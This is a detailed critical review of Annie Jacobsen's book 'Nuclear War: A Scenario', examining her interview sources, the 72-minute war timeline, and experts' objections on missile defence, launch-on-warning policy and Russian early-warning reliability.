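# Annie Jacobsen's Nuclear War: A Scenario: the 72-minute war, the argument behind it and its critics

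## What the book is and whom Jacobsen interviewed

*Nuclear War: A Scenario* is a 2024 book by the American journalist Annie Jacobsen. She imagines, minute by minute, how a surprise North Korean attack on the United States could grow within 72 minutes into a war that destroys the United States, Russia and much of Europe. Jacobsen calls the book non-fiction. Although the war is invented, she describes real satellites, bunkers and procedures as accurately as she could from sources who may not have told her everything.

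Jacobsen had written six books before this one, all on American military and intelligence programmes. They include *Area 51*, on the secret air base in Nevada, *The Pentagon's Brain*, on the Defense Department's research agency DARPA, and *Surprise, Kill, Vanish*, on the CIA's paramilitary teams. She was a Pulitzer Prize finalist in 2016, according to her British publisher, Penguin. Officials she met while writing those books kept telling her, with some pride, that they had spent their careers preventing nuclear war. In *'Nuclear war happens in seconds and minutes, not days and weeks'*, she says this left her wondering what would happen if they failed.

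Jacobsen turned her wondering into a project during Donald Trump's first term, when he threatened North Korea with "fire and fury". She told Mechanic (2024), in *An interview with Annie Jacobsen, author of 'Nuclear War'*, that she had watched the commanders of the US nuclear forces discuss the danger on C-SPAN, the public-affairs channel. She started interviewing people during the COVID pandemic, when they had more time to talk.

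Deterrence, which fails in Jacobsen's story, means preventing an attack by threatening a retaliation the attacker could not accept. Two kinds of missile matter most to the plot. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from land, reaches another continent in about half an hour and cannot be recalled. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) can be fired from much closer to its target and so arrive sooner. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) runs the American nuclear forces from a base in Nebraska. Jacobsen told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that about 150,000 people serve under its commander. The decision to use nuclear weapons belongs to the president, who can order it without anyone else's consent. Specialists call this sole authority. During the "fire and fury" period, members of Congress were unsure whether the president had this power and asked for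 a report, which confirmed it.

Jacobsen's argument depends most on the term "general nuclear war", which means an exchange in which the nuclear powers use most of their ready weapons. In *Nuclear War*, she argues that a single strike on Washington would "almost certainly" lead to one.

### How the book is built

The prologue describes a one-megaton bomb exploding over the Pentagon. Part I covers the history in thirty pages. Parts II, III and IV narrate the war in three acts of 24 minutes each, and Part V follows the survivors through "the next 24 months and beyond". Between scenes, Jacobsen includes short history lessons on subjects such as the ICBM and the president's emergency satchel.

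The three acts cover the same number of minutes, but in the paperback the first takes up 108 pages, the second 94 and the third 46. Most of the book is therefore about Americans detecting an attack and deciding what to do, the subjects Jacobsen's sources knew best. She says little about why North Korea would attack. She told 80,000 Hours that other authors had covered the politics that might lead to a nuclear war, and that she wanted to go from launch to nuclear winter. She said her aim was to show in detail how horrifying such a war would be, and she hoped the book would have the kind of effect that the television film *The Day After* had on Ronald Reagan in 1983.

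### The plan of 1960

Part I begins in December 1960 at the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command, the Air Force organisation that STRATCOM later replaced. Its commander, General Thomas Power, was presenting the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, which merged the armed services' separate nuclear target lists into one attack on the Soviet Union and China. The secretary of defense and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, were in the audience. John Rubel, a business executive turned defence official, sat in the second row. He said nothing that day and, by Jacobsen's account, nothing about it for the next 48 years. He then published an 82-page memoir, Rubel (2008), in *Doomsday Delayed*, which hardly anyone noticed.

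Rubel remembered two airmen climbing stepladders at either end of a 150-foot wall of maps and letting down one clear plastic sheet after another, each marked with the explosions from a further wave of bombers, until the marks covered Moscow. The planners had assigned 40 megatons to that city alone. Rubel put this at about 4,000 times the Hiroshima bomb. Jacobsen repeats the figure, although a few pages later she gives the Hiroshima bomb as 15 kilotons, which makes the ratio about 2,700. Moscow would be destroyed either way, but the error shows that she repeated a witness's recollection without correcting it.

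She puts the expected deaths at 600 million, a fifth of everyone then alive. The figure has a history of its own. Daniel Ellsberg, the defence analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, said that the Joint Chiefs gave it to the Kennedy White House in 1961. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* Ellsberg describes a graph that started at 275 million immediate deaths and rose to 325 million after six months. Those were for the Soviet Union and China only. Asked for a world total, the Chiefs added roughly 100 million in Eastern Europe, 100 million among America's own allies in Western Europe and 100 million in neighbouring countries such as Finland, Austria and India, as Ellsberg told The Real News Network. (The two numbers on the graph also happen to add up to 600 million, and some summaries of the book add them. They shouldn't: the second already contains the first.)

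Historians have had trouble finding the paper. Burr (2023), who studies declassified nuclear records, calls the documentary trail "elusive" and points to another Joint Chiefs report, from June 1961, that implies 212 million dead. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) divides that total into 108 million Soviet citizens and 104 million Chinese, and adds 2.3 million Poles. Part of the gap arises because Ellsberg's figure includes more than 250 million dead outside the two target countries. But even within those two countries, his figure is 325 million, compared with 212 million in the Joint Chiefs report. Ellsberg was a well-placed witness who reported seeing the figure of 600 million, but Jacobsen states it with more certainty than the record supports.

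One man who was there, General David Shoup, commandant of the Marine Corps, objected at a meeting the next day. In Jacobsen's version, he said that a plan that "murders 300 million Chinese when it might not even be their war" was not a good plan, nor the American way. In History News Network's version, Shoup speaks only of "millions of Chinese", and Power has just said he hopes nobody thinks of sparing China because it would "really screw up the plan". The exchange is well enough attested, but the 300 million is nearly three times what the Joint Chiefs estimated for China six months later.

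More people outside the room shared Shoup's disapproval of the plan than the scene suggests. President Eisenhower reportedly said it "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", and Navy leaders and the White House science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, were also deeply critical, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. They had reason to be critical, because the planners had set aside three 80-kiloton bombs for a Russian city the size of Nagasaki, which one 20-kiloton bomb had devastated.

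Jacobsen uses this history to explain how the present system came about. It shows that responsible officials could approve something monstrous in an orderly meeting, but it is weaker evidence about today. McGowan's *Annie Jacobsen on the horror, and unwinnability, of nuclear war* reproduces an extract from the book that calls the 1960s plan "utter madness" and adds that it "almost certainly remains so today". The claim about today is Jacobsen's inference. The government has never declassified any SIOP, according to the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, let alone the plans that succeeded it. The American stockpile has also fallen from a peak of about 31,000 warheads in 1967 to about 5,000.

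### The forty-seven

For the present day, Jacobsen relies on interviews, and she lists 47 interviewees at the front of the book. By a rough sorting, seven held senior civilian posts in defence, the White House, emergency management or law enforcement. Eight served in uniform, including a commander of the submarine force. Fourteen were weapons designers, engineers or scientists who worked mostly for the government and its contractors, and two were CIA officers. Another fifteen are professors, analysts and journalists, most of whom study nuclear weapons from outside government. The last is an archaeologist, included for the book's closing pages on what might be dug up in the distant future.

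Rowe (2026), in *An excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Nuclear War*, repeats the publicity claim of "dozens of exclusive new interviews", but not all of the 47 can be new. The physicist Marvin Goldberger died in 2014, the laser pioneer Charles Townes in 2015 and the computer engineer Jay Forrester in 2016, years before Jacobsen began interviewing for this project. She had talked to them for earlier books.

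Eight of the names carry much of the story:

| Interviewee | Former post or field | What Jacobsen took from the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Kehler | Commander of STRATCOM | The time scale: the world "could end in the next couple of hours" |
| William Perry | Secretary of defense | A false alarm in 1979, launching under warning, and how a defense secretary might think |
| Leon Panetta | Secretary of defense, CIA director, White House chief of staff | How little presidents prepare; the route of US missiles over Russia |
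| Richard Garwin | Designer of the first thermonuclear device | The fear of a lone, irrational attacker |
| Theodore Postol | Adviser to the head of the Navy; MIT professor | What the president's list of strike options is like |
| Jon Wolfsthal | Adviser to President Obama | The reasoning behind a large, early counterattack |
| Craig Fugate | Head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency | What help survivors could expect |
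| Brian Toon | Atmospheric scientist | Nuclear winter |

These contributions differ considerably in kind. Perry's is a first-hand account of a false alarm. In 1979, as a senior Pentagon research official, he took a call in the middle of the night and heard that hundreds of Soviet missiles were on their way from land and sea. He learned in a second call that someone had loaded a training tape of a simulated war. Jacobsen told 80,000 Hours that she could still hear the terror in Perry's voice. His account is strong evidence that the warning system has misled the people who rely on it.

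Panetta had watched a president at close range as chief of staff, and he thought nuclear war came far behind domestic politics among the president's concerns. Jacobsen told Mechanic that Panetta also admitted to having known almost nothing about nuclear operations while he ran the CIA. Postol knows something of the Black Book, the document of strike options that goes everywhere with the president. He worries that it is so simplified that a president might barely understand what he was authorising. But Postol served in the Pentagon in the 1980s, so his knowledge may be out of date.

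FEMA plans for protecting people in hurricanes and floods, but Fugate's professional judgement was that after a nuclear war there would be nobody left to protect. He told Jacobsen that any survivors would have to "self-survive", and he hoped they had stocked Pedialyte, a rehydration drink, against the effects of radiation sickness. Jacobsen also asked Glen McDuff, a weapons engineer and historian at the Los Alamos laboratory, whether a senior officer might refuse a launch order. His answer, that she would do better to bet on the lottery, was an informed hunch about an event that has never happened.

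Some of the book's sources are unnamed. Jacobsen interviewed people on the record, on background and on deep background. She describes deep background as a source taking her to the edge of what can legally be known, often by giving her keywords for material the government has already declassified. Slayton (2024), in *How Annie Jacobsen mapped out 'Nuclear War'*, reports that she filled gaps in the interviews with declassified papers and memoirs. Readers can retrace much of this work through the book's forty pages of notes, but they can't check what unnamed sources hinted at.

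She also showed drafts to McDuff, Postol, Wolfsthal, Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, and Charles Moore, a retired lieutenant general. All but Moore are also on the interview list, so these readers were mostly sources checking how she had used their material. Errors still turned up. In an early version the Americans fired two interceptors at the incoming missile; a general explained that they would not have time to shoot, look and shoot again, and the printed book has four. A lieutenant general who had run such scenarios for NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attack, read the text during the last fact-checking. Jacobsen told Mechanic she half hoped to hear that she must cut something because a secret missile shield existed, but she heard nothing like that.

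### What such testimony can support

People like these are good witnesses to procedure, such as who telephones whom, what the president carries, how long a missile flies and what has gone wrong before. Where several of them agree and a document backs them up, there is little reason for doubt. They are also good witnesses to what officials fear. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, told Jacobsen that everyone in Washington most fears a "Bolt out of the Blue", meaning an attack without a prior crisis or warning. But people can fear an attack most because it would be the worst, without thinking it at all likely. Jacobsen's war also starts with one missile, whereas the official phrase she quotes is an "unwarned large [nuclear] attack".

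The interviews are a much weaker source on current war plans. A note above the list describes the nuclear command positions as "formerly held". Perry left office in 1997, and Panetta and Kehler left in 2013. Anyone who knew the 2024 plans could not lawfully have described them.

The list of interviewees also doesn't include a president. Jacobsen told 80,000 Hours that, according to several advisers, presidents prefer not to think about nuclear war, and that until a former president talks, the public has only the advisers' word. She would also have liked a chairman of the Joint Chiefs on the record. She lists no Russian or North Korean officials at all, although the plot depends on what the leaders in Moscow and Pyongyang decide to do. Pavel Podvig, who studied in Moscow, is an independent expert on Russian forces, and her two North Korea specialists work at American think tanks.

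Jacobsen's interviewees are sincerely alarmed and well informed, but their views are probably not a fair sample of what former officials think. She writes that all her sources know nuclear war is insane, and that this is why so many went on the record. She told Slayton that several were in their eighties and nineties and thought the danger was as great as in the Cold War. Someone who thinks the present arrangements work tolerably well has less reason to spend hours with a reporter writing about how they could fail.

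Jacobsen can source each step of the scenario, in the sense that the equipment exists and an expert agrees the step could happen. The whole sequence may still be improbable, because every step has to go wrong in turn. Suppose, for illustration, that ten steps must follow the launch of the first missile, and that each has a four-in-five chance of happening once the one before it has. After a launch, all ten would happen about one time in nine.

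## From the North Korean launch to the order to retaliate

At 3:03 p.m. Washington time on 30 March, a Hwasong-17 carrying a one-megaton warhead lifts off from a field 20 miles outside Pyongyang. The Hwasong-17 is a North Korean ICBM nicknamed "the Monster" for its size. American early-warning satellites 22,300 miles up detect the heat of the missile's exhaust in less than a second. A launch alone does not mean war. In *A lightning attack from North Korea on Washington* (2024), an extract adapted for the Daily Mail, Jacobsen points out that North Korea had tested more than 100 missiles since January 2022 without announcing any of them. Those tests commonly headed for the Sea of Japan, but within about half a minute analysts can tell that this missile is heading for the East Coast.

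Theodore Postol, the MIT missile expert, calculated for Jacobsen that the Monster would take 33 minutes to arrive. She found the equivalent for a Russian missile, 26 minutes and 40 seconds, in the papers of Herbert York, the Pentagon's chief scientist in 1960. In *What to Expect if Nuclear War Breaks Out*, she divides the Russian flight into five minutes of powered ascent, 20 minutes of coasting through space and 100 seconds of descent. The satellites track hot exhaust, so the Monster becomes much harder to follow when its engines stop, a little over four minutes after launch.

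The president hears of the launch at 3 minutes and 15 seconds, according to the timings in Collina's *When the World Ends in 72 Minutes* (2024), a review for the Arms Control Association. The secretary of defense telephones him from the bunker under the Pentagon, and the president learns that he will have six minutes to choose a response. At about nine minutes, a radar in Alaska picks up the missile coming over the horizon and confirms the attack. The United States fires an interceptor, which misses, and then three more, which also miss.

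The president is now in a bunker under the East Wing with the military aide who carries the emergency satchel. The satchel holds the Black Book of strike options, which a former aide compared to the menu at a Denny's diner. The president asks the chairman of the Joint Chiefs what to do, and the chairman says he can only advise. The secretary of defense wants to call Moscow and Beijing first, and warns that launching now "all but guarantees a wider war". Others press for an immediate strike. The chairman recommends an option called Charlie, which would destroy North Korea's leadership and forces and might also kill up to four million Chinese people. The president is reaching for the laminated card that proves his identity when ten armed Secret Service agents burst in and carry him off to his helicopter.

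About 16 minutes after the first launch, the satellites detect a second missile, rising from the Pacific 350 miles off California. Nobody knows whose submarine fired it, though everyone guesses North Korea's. It destroys Diablo Canyon, the only nuclear power plant still running in the state, and scatters its spent fuel as fallout. The president hears of this as his helicopter takes off. At minute 23 he orders an attack on North Korea with 82 warheads: 50 on Minuteman ICBMs, one each, and 32 on eight Trident submarine missiles. During the flight he also gives the STRATCOM commander a code to fire more weapons if the president dies. He then parachutes from the helicopter, strapped to an agent.

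At 3:36 p.m. the Monster's warhead explodes at the Pentagon. In the prologue, which Rowe reproduces, Jacobsen describes a fireball 5,700 feet across that kills all 27,000 people in the building at once. A few pages later she gives it a radius of 1.1 miles, which would make it twice as wide. At a baseball stadium two and a half miles away, the clothes of most of the 35,000 spectators catch fire. The heat causes deep burns in roughly a million people, and she expects nine in ten of them to die. The Washington area has ten specialised burn beds, and the country has about 2,000. The separate fires merge into a firestorm covering 100 square miles or more.

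### A surprise attack by North Korea

Jacobsen got her opening from the weapons designer Richard Garwin. When she asked him what the most dangerous threat was, he described a narcissistic madman with a nuclear arsenal and the attitude "après moi, le déluge". She told 80,000 Hours that she took him to mean North Korea, because it gives no notice of its missile tests and keeps its nuclear programme secret. She also thought her story didn't need a cause for the war, which "just happens".

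This is weak evidence for such a large premise. A small state that fears invasion has obvious reasons to hide its weapons, so its secrecy isn't a sign of madness. Michael Ard, a retired CIA officer who reviewed the book for the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, thought North Korea's leaders still seemed "more committed to survival than national suicide". He added that an attack like the one in the book would be an intelligence failure "of the highest magnitude".

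Responsible Statecraft's *Cartoonish claims about nuclear war scenario are unhelpful* makes the complaint most sharply. Jacobsen herself calls an unprovoked first strike national suicide, and she offers as motives paranoia and resentment of satellite photographs that show North Korea dark at night. She cites the brutality of its ruler, Kim Jong Un, as evidence that he might be a "nihilistic madman", but a man who lives in luxury while his people starve has every reason to keep things as they are.

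The reviewer prefers *The 2020 Commission Report*, a novel by the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis whose plot doesn't depend on anyone being mad. In it, a North Korean radar crew mistakes a malfunctioning South Korean airliner for a bomber, and fighting breaks out. Donald Trump makes threats to calm things down, but they convince Kim that an invasion has begun.

Starting with a crisis, as Lewis does, would change the rest of Jacobsen's plot. After a week of fighting in Korea, the president would have had briefings, advisers would probably have opened lines to Moscow and Beijing, and the Secret Service might already have moved him out of Washington. But everyone would also be more frightened and readier to believe a false warning. Because Jacobsen's attack is a bolt out of the blue, her president is as unprepared as possible, and much of the panic in her first act depends on that.

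Collina defends Jacobsen by saying that the attack can make her point even if it is very unlikely, since deterrence depends on leaders staying rational and nobody can guarantee that they will. This is a fair defense of the scenario as a warning about a rare event, but it doesn't help anyone judge how rare the event is. FEMA also classes nuclear war, along with asteroid strikes, as "low probability, high consequence".

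Jacobsen credits North Korea with 50 warheads, which matches the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2025 estimate. The power of the warhead in the book is more doubtful. Most estimates of North Korea's largest test, in 2017, run from about 100 to 250 kilotons, so the book's bomb is at least four times as powerful as anything the country is likely to have exploded. A 250-kiloton bomb would still destroy the Pentagon, but the area of severe blast would be about 40 per cent as large. Through 2025 North Korea had tested its ICBMs only on steep paths that ended in nearby seas, so it was unclear whether a warhead would survive re-entry at full range.

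The submarine is the least plausible piece of hardware in the story. North Korea has one experimental missile submarine and a converted older boat that it launched in 2023. Both are diesel-electric, so they must regularly come up for air, and California is more than 5,000 miles away. Jacobsen chose a short-range missile, so her submarine has to come within 350 miles of the coast undetected. In 2025, state media published pictures of a nuclear-powered submarine under construction, which might one day make the voyage plausible. Jacobsen told 80,000 Hours that North Korea "may or may not have" missile submarines, yet in her plot the president gives the order to retaliate only after a missile from one has hit California.

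### Four interceptors miss

The United States has 44 interceptors, in Alaska and California, to stop a small ICBM attack. Each releases a device that must collide with the warhead in space. Jacobsen counts 20 tests, nine of which failed, and concludes that the Monster has a 55 per cent chance of being shot down.

Jacobsen's 55 per cent is the chance that one interceptor hits, but the Americans in her scenario fire four. If the misses were unrelated, all four would miss about once in 24 attempts (0.45⁴), so on her figure the defence would usually work.

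The test record has also improved. The Missile Defense Agency's next attempt, in December 2023, succeeded, bringing the total to 12 successes in 21 attempts. All four intercept tests from 2014 to 2023 succeeded, so most of the failures involved older versions of the equipment.

But the misses may be related, which is the better argument for Jacobsen's version. In the book the missile also releases five decoys. With no air in space to slow it, a light balloon travels alongside a heavy warhead, and Postol has argued for decades that an interceptor's heat sensor can't reliably tell them apart. If one interceptor misses because of a decoy, the next three probably will too, so firing four would improve the odds only slightly over firing one.

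Peter Huessy, a fellow at the National Institute for Deterrence Studies, wrote in a hostile review for *Global Security Review* that Postol had been wrong about Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, and that experience was showing missile defences to be far more effective than Postol believed. Postol's record on Iron Dome is a reason to check his claims, but it is weak evidence about defence against ICBMs, because Iron Dome hits short-range rockets inside the atmosphere, where air resistance strips away light decoys. A study group of the American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, concluded in 2025 that reliably defending the United States against even a few North Korean ICBMs remained a very hard problem, with decoys among the main reasons.

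So four misses are believable if North Korea has decoys that work, and nobody outside the country knows whether it does. Ard adds that flawed defences might still discourage a surprise attack. A leader who fires a single missile risks having it intercepted and losing his country anyway, which makes the book's opening even stranger.

### Whether the president has to launch at once

A government with a policy of launch on warning intends to fire once its sensors confirm an attack, before any warhead lands. An option to launch under attack means only that the forces can fire that quickly if the president chooses. A government that rides out an attack waits until the warheads have landed and then retaliates with whatever weapons survive.

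Jacobsen holds that the United States has a policy of launch on warning. Her main source is William Perry, the former secretary of defense, who told her, "Once we are warned of a nuclear attack, we prepare to launch." He added that this was policy and that "we do not wait". Huessy says the country has neither a launch-on-warning nor a launch-under-attack policy, but an option that "requires nothing of the president", who can use the ICBMs before, during or after an enemy strike.

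The published texts favour Huessy. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, quoted in *Prove It* (McDonnell 2018), the first Trump administration promised to keep some forces on daily alert and "retain the option of launching those forces promptly". The Biden administration wrote in its 2022 review that the United States could launch under attack but did not rely on doing so, because its forces could withstand a first strike. Even Perry's first sentence is about preparing to launch, which a president free to decide whether to launch would also want.

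Jacobsen responded to this objection by telling 80,000 Hours that "pundits with PhDs" get very upset about the phrase, that "there's no policy that says you don't do that", and that what matters is what commanders would urge on the president. Her answer fails as an account of the official position, because the absence of a ban is not a policy, but it is much stronger as a description of how the system might work in practice. According to the National Security Archive (2019), officials wrote both launch on warning and launch under attack into the war plan during the Carter and Reagan years. General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces as the Cold War ended, said planners had in practice built arrangements that pushed the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack".

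Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading analyst of nuclear command, also studied this pressure, which insiders call "jamming the president." The STRATCOM commander has trained to obtain a launch order and concentrates on getting one. The president has probably never rehearsed, and to refuse, he would have to overrule people who have rehearsed for years, all within a few minutes. He would be free to do so, but fewer presidents might refuse than the official wording suggests.

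Presidents have disliked the arrangement too. According to the National Security Archive (2001), George W. Bush called the ability to launch within minutes of warning an "unnecessary vestige" of the Cold War when he was a candidate in 2000. He left it in place as president. Barack Obama told the Pentagon in 2013 to look for ways to rely on it less, but he also kept it.

McDonnell criticizes the 2018 review for not weighing the danger of a surprise attack against the danger of a mistaken launch. Keeping forces on alert helps against a surprise attack, which he considers unlikely because American submarines would survive to retaliate, but it also makes a mistaken launch more likely. He lists several scares, including one in which a 46-cent computer chip failed and the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken by a false report of 220 Soviet submarine missiles.

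#### Where the six minutes come from

Jacobsen's six-minute figure comes from Ronald Reagan's memoirs, in which he complained of having "six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope". The 80,000 Hours interviewer asked her why it was six minutes and not ten or 20, since the missile flies for half an hour. Jacobsen said that people had reported different numbers and that she used Reagan's because the quotation was so striking.

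Reagan's six minutes are roughly the flight time of a missile fired from a nearby submarine, so they don't apply to an ICBM from Korea. In the sentence before he gives that figure, he says that missiles from Soviet submarines off the East Coast could reach the White House in six or eight minutes. Jacobsen's president takes almost 20 minutes to order retaliation. He hears of the attack at 3 minutes and 15 seconds and gives the order at minute 23, before the Pentagon is hit.

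#### What kind of launch this is

The order also comes after a nuclear explosion on American soil. Jacobsen defines launch on warning as firing "before any nuclear bomb strikes U.S. soil", so her president doesn't launch on warning, as Collina also noticed. He comes close at around minute 12, when he reaches for his card based only on satellite and radar reports, and only the Secret Service stops him. By minute 23 a false alarm is no longer possible, although the advisers are still guessing about who fired the submarine missile. The false alarm Perry experienced in 1979 is better evidence of the danger of launching by mistake than anything in the scenario.

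"Use them or lose them" doesn't explain the order either. The phrase refers to the 400 American ICBMs, which sit in silos at known locations. A president who waited could lose most of them to hundreds of incoming Russian warheads, but not to two North Korean ones, and in the book neither of those is heading for a silo. The 14 missile submarines would be safe in any case. Ard cites the phrase from page 241 as part of the American response to North Korea, but it comes from a scene almost half an hour later, when Russian missiles are on their way. Collina also attributes the rush to the vulnerability of the ICBMs, which can't be right for this first decision.

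The two missiles do threaten the president, who will die if he stays in Washington. Collina suggests moving him first and letting him decide afterwards, with better information. If he died on the way, a successor could give the order.

Jon Wolfsthal, a former Obama adviser, gave Jacobsen a better explanation, which planners call damage limitation. A country that has fired one missile will probably fire more, so the president should destroy the rest before they launch. This reasoning holds even if every American weapon is safe. It also explains the size of the strike. General John Hyten, a former STRATCOM commander, told CNN that the United States would answer one North Korean missile with one of its own, and two with two. But Jacobsen's other sources expected about 80, and she told 80,000 Hours that Blair had reached a similar number in a monograph.

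Limiting damage requires speed but not ICBMs. Blair estimated that submarines could fire about 200 warheads at North Korea roughly 15 minutes after an order, more than twice as many as the president uses, without sending any over Russia. Warrior Maven, a defence news site, reports Jacobsen's reply that submarines can't launch within the six-minute window. But that window is for making the decision, and the president has already overrun it. In the book, the haste doesn't limit the damage, because North Korea has launched another ICBM by the time the first American warheads arrive at about minute 52.

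## How the war spreads to Russia and the rest of the world

By minute 33 the Pentagon has been destroyed, the president lies injured in the Maryland woods, and 50 American missiles are flying over Russia towards North Korea. At Serpukhov-15, the station south-west of Moscow that receives data from Russia's early-warning satellites, the commander sees hundreds of missiles instead of 50 and passes on the alarm. An American submarine in the Pacific then fires eight Tridents, and Russian operators in the Far East mistake their decoys for more warheads. At about minute 38 the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs reaches a Russian general, who tells him, "Your president should have called us by now," and hangs up.

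The Russian president, in a bunker in Siberia, believes advisers who tell him that Washington is trying to destroy Russia's leadership. At about minute 45 he launches some 1,000 warheads at the United States. Submarines add nearly 200 more, and others fire at NATO bases in Europe. The American secretary of defense, newly sworn in as acting president, asks himself why hundreds of millions more people should die, but he gives in and orders an attack on 975 targets in Russia. The STRATCOM commander already has the codes and would have fired anyway.

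The Trident warheads reach Pyongyang at minute 52. North Korea's leader, deep underground, attacks South Korea with chemical weapons and sets off a nuclear weapon aboard a satellite 300 miles above the United States. The explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that sends damaging surges through wires and circuits, and the power grid fails. The last Russian warheads land at minute 72. Soot from the burning cities then brings a nuclear winter of a decade or more, and five billion people die.

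The evidence that North Korea has a pulse weapon is thin. Jacobsen told 80,000 Hours that Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst who helped run a US commission on the threat, had heard from Russian generals that the technology reached North Korea "by accident". Other experts assured her that such a weapon would do catastrophic damage, but they weren't addressing whether North Korea has one. The plot doesn't need the weapon, since the Russian missiles are already in the air by the time it is used. Jacobsen's larger claim, that an attack by North Korea would end in general nuclear war, depends on what happens in the 20 minutes before that.

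### Fifty missiles over Russia

Jacobsen learned from Hans Kristensen that American land-based missiles can't reach North Korea without crossing Russia. She found this so odd that she checked it with Leon Panetta, who confirmed it. She told 80,000 Hours that he also conceded it was a major problem.

The shape of the globe explains the route over Russia better than the missiles' limited range, which is the reason Jacobsen gives. A ballistic missile follows close to the shortest line between two points. The line from the silos in Wyoming to Pyongyang is about 6,000 miles long and passes over Alaska and the Russian Far East. The other way round the world is three times as far.

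Only 50 of the 82 warheads take this route, one on each Minuteman. The other 32, four on each of eight Tridents, approach from the Pacific and don't need to cross Russia. An American missile submarine carries up to 20 Tridents, so the one in the book could have delivered 80 of the 82 warheads by itself at four per missile. The land-based missiles don't save time either, since in the book they launch more than ten minutes before the Tridents and arrive after them.

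So the overflight is real but avoidable. It happens only if the president picks an option that includes the Minutemen and no one has prepared a sensible alternative. Panetta knew about the route, and STRATCOM's planners must know too. It would be strange if they had never written an option for North Korea that avoids it, although nobody outside the government can check.

With a few minutes of good tracking, the Russians should also be able to tell from the missiles' route whether the target is Moscow or Pyongyang. Missiles aimed at Moscow would come over the Arctic, not over Alaska. Jacobsen answers that Russia doesn't have good tracking.

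### What the Russian satellites can see

Russia's current Tundra early-warning satellites follow elongated orbits that keep them high over the northern hemisphere for hours at a time. They look for the heat of rocket exhaust and can apparently detect it against the Earth, whereas their Soviet predecessors looked for it against the blackness of space. Hendrickx's *EKS* traces the system to a 1999 plan and a 2002 contract, after a decade in which Russia had been too poor to start anything new.

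Russia planned a system of ten satellites. It had launched six by March 2025, of which three were probably still working. At the end of that year, the satellites' orbits suggested that only one was still working. Other satellite-watchers then pointed out that four of them had begun drifting west at the same time, which looked more like a planned move than a series of breakdowns, and that their radio signals seemed normal. In January 2026 it was still unclear how many were working.

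Jacobsen told 80,000 Hours that the Russian system can mistake clouds or sunlight for exhaust and can see more missiles than there are. A Soviet satellite made this kind of error in 1983. The public evidence that Tundra has the same fault is much weaker, and Ard says only that the system "is thought to be unreliable". A constellation that is short of satellites is also more likely to miss a launch than to report 50 missiles as hundreds. Russia also relies more on its ring of ground radars than on its satellites, so the plot requires both the satellites and the radar operators to overcount the missiles within a quarter of an hour.

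### Whether Russia would fire on a warning

Suppose the false count does reach Moscow. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes what Soviet procedure required next. The duty officer at the General Staff set up a conference call that probably had to include the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they used their nuclear briefcases, known as Cheget, to send a preliminary command. This command only made the system physically able to carry out a launch order, which it can't do in peacetime. The General Staff then waited for confirmation of the attack, which normally meant detecting nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The leaders could order a launch only after that, and they could also decide not to.

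The first explosions might kill the leaders, so the preliminary command also authorised a reserve command post to give the order if it detected explosions and had lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff.

Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. Their radars on Soviet territory would detect incoming missiles too late, and satellites could confirm an attack but would add little time to think. They also believed they could wait. The assumption in one document that Podvig cites was that only about 15 per cent of the mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the 1980s the Soviet Union moved towards firing during an attack, but even then it would have waited for the first explosions.

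If Russia's leaders still wait for an explosion on their own soil before they fire, Jacobsen's war does not spread beyond the United States and North Korea, because none of the 82 warheads lands in Russia.

This may have changed. Russia's 2020 doctrine reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if it receives "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig accepts that the wording allows launch on warning, but suspects it may be meant to make an attacker less certain. He thinks the basic procedures have not changed because the geography has not. Carnegie Moscow Center (2015), however, saw "absolutely no reason to believe" that either country had given up the launch-on-warning strike. Carnegie Endowment (2015) noted that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia had ever said explicitly that it would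 rather wait. It considered launch on warning the riskiest scenario because a malfunction or a provocation could set it off.

Jacobsen cites Podvig on how poor the satellites are. But Podvig's paper suggests that Russian officers also know this and follow procedures that don't require trusting the satellites. A Russian launch at minute 45 is compatible with the published doctrine, but it goes against most of what is known about how the system was built.

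### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

Soviet and Russian officers have disbelieved missile alarms before. On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at Serpukhov-15 reported one American missile and, a few minutes later, several more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had his crew check the equipment, which seemed to be working, and the satellite's visual image, which showed no launch. He reported a false alarm. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, the Americans wouldn't start a war with a handful of missiles, and the new system wasn't yet reliable. A commission later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

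Podvig thinks the many people who credit Petrov with saving the world overstate the danger. The alarm had already gone up the chain automatically, as others had before it, and the General Staff and the leadership would at most have sent the preliminary command.

In January 1995 a Russian radar picked up a large research rocket rising from northern Norway towards the North Pole. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar crew. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to talk to his commanders. Podvig doubts even this, because there is some evidence that on the day after the launch officials showed Yeltsin how the briefcase worked. In no account did anyone send the preliminary command.

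In January 1978 the Soviet Union had a less famous false alarm similar to the training-tape alarm that woke William Perry. The commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East was showing a visiting party official how the system worked, and he ran the computer in training mode without telling his superiors. They received a warning of a missile attack from China, which the early-warning army's command centre cancelled about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

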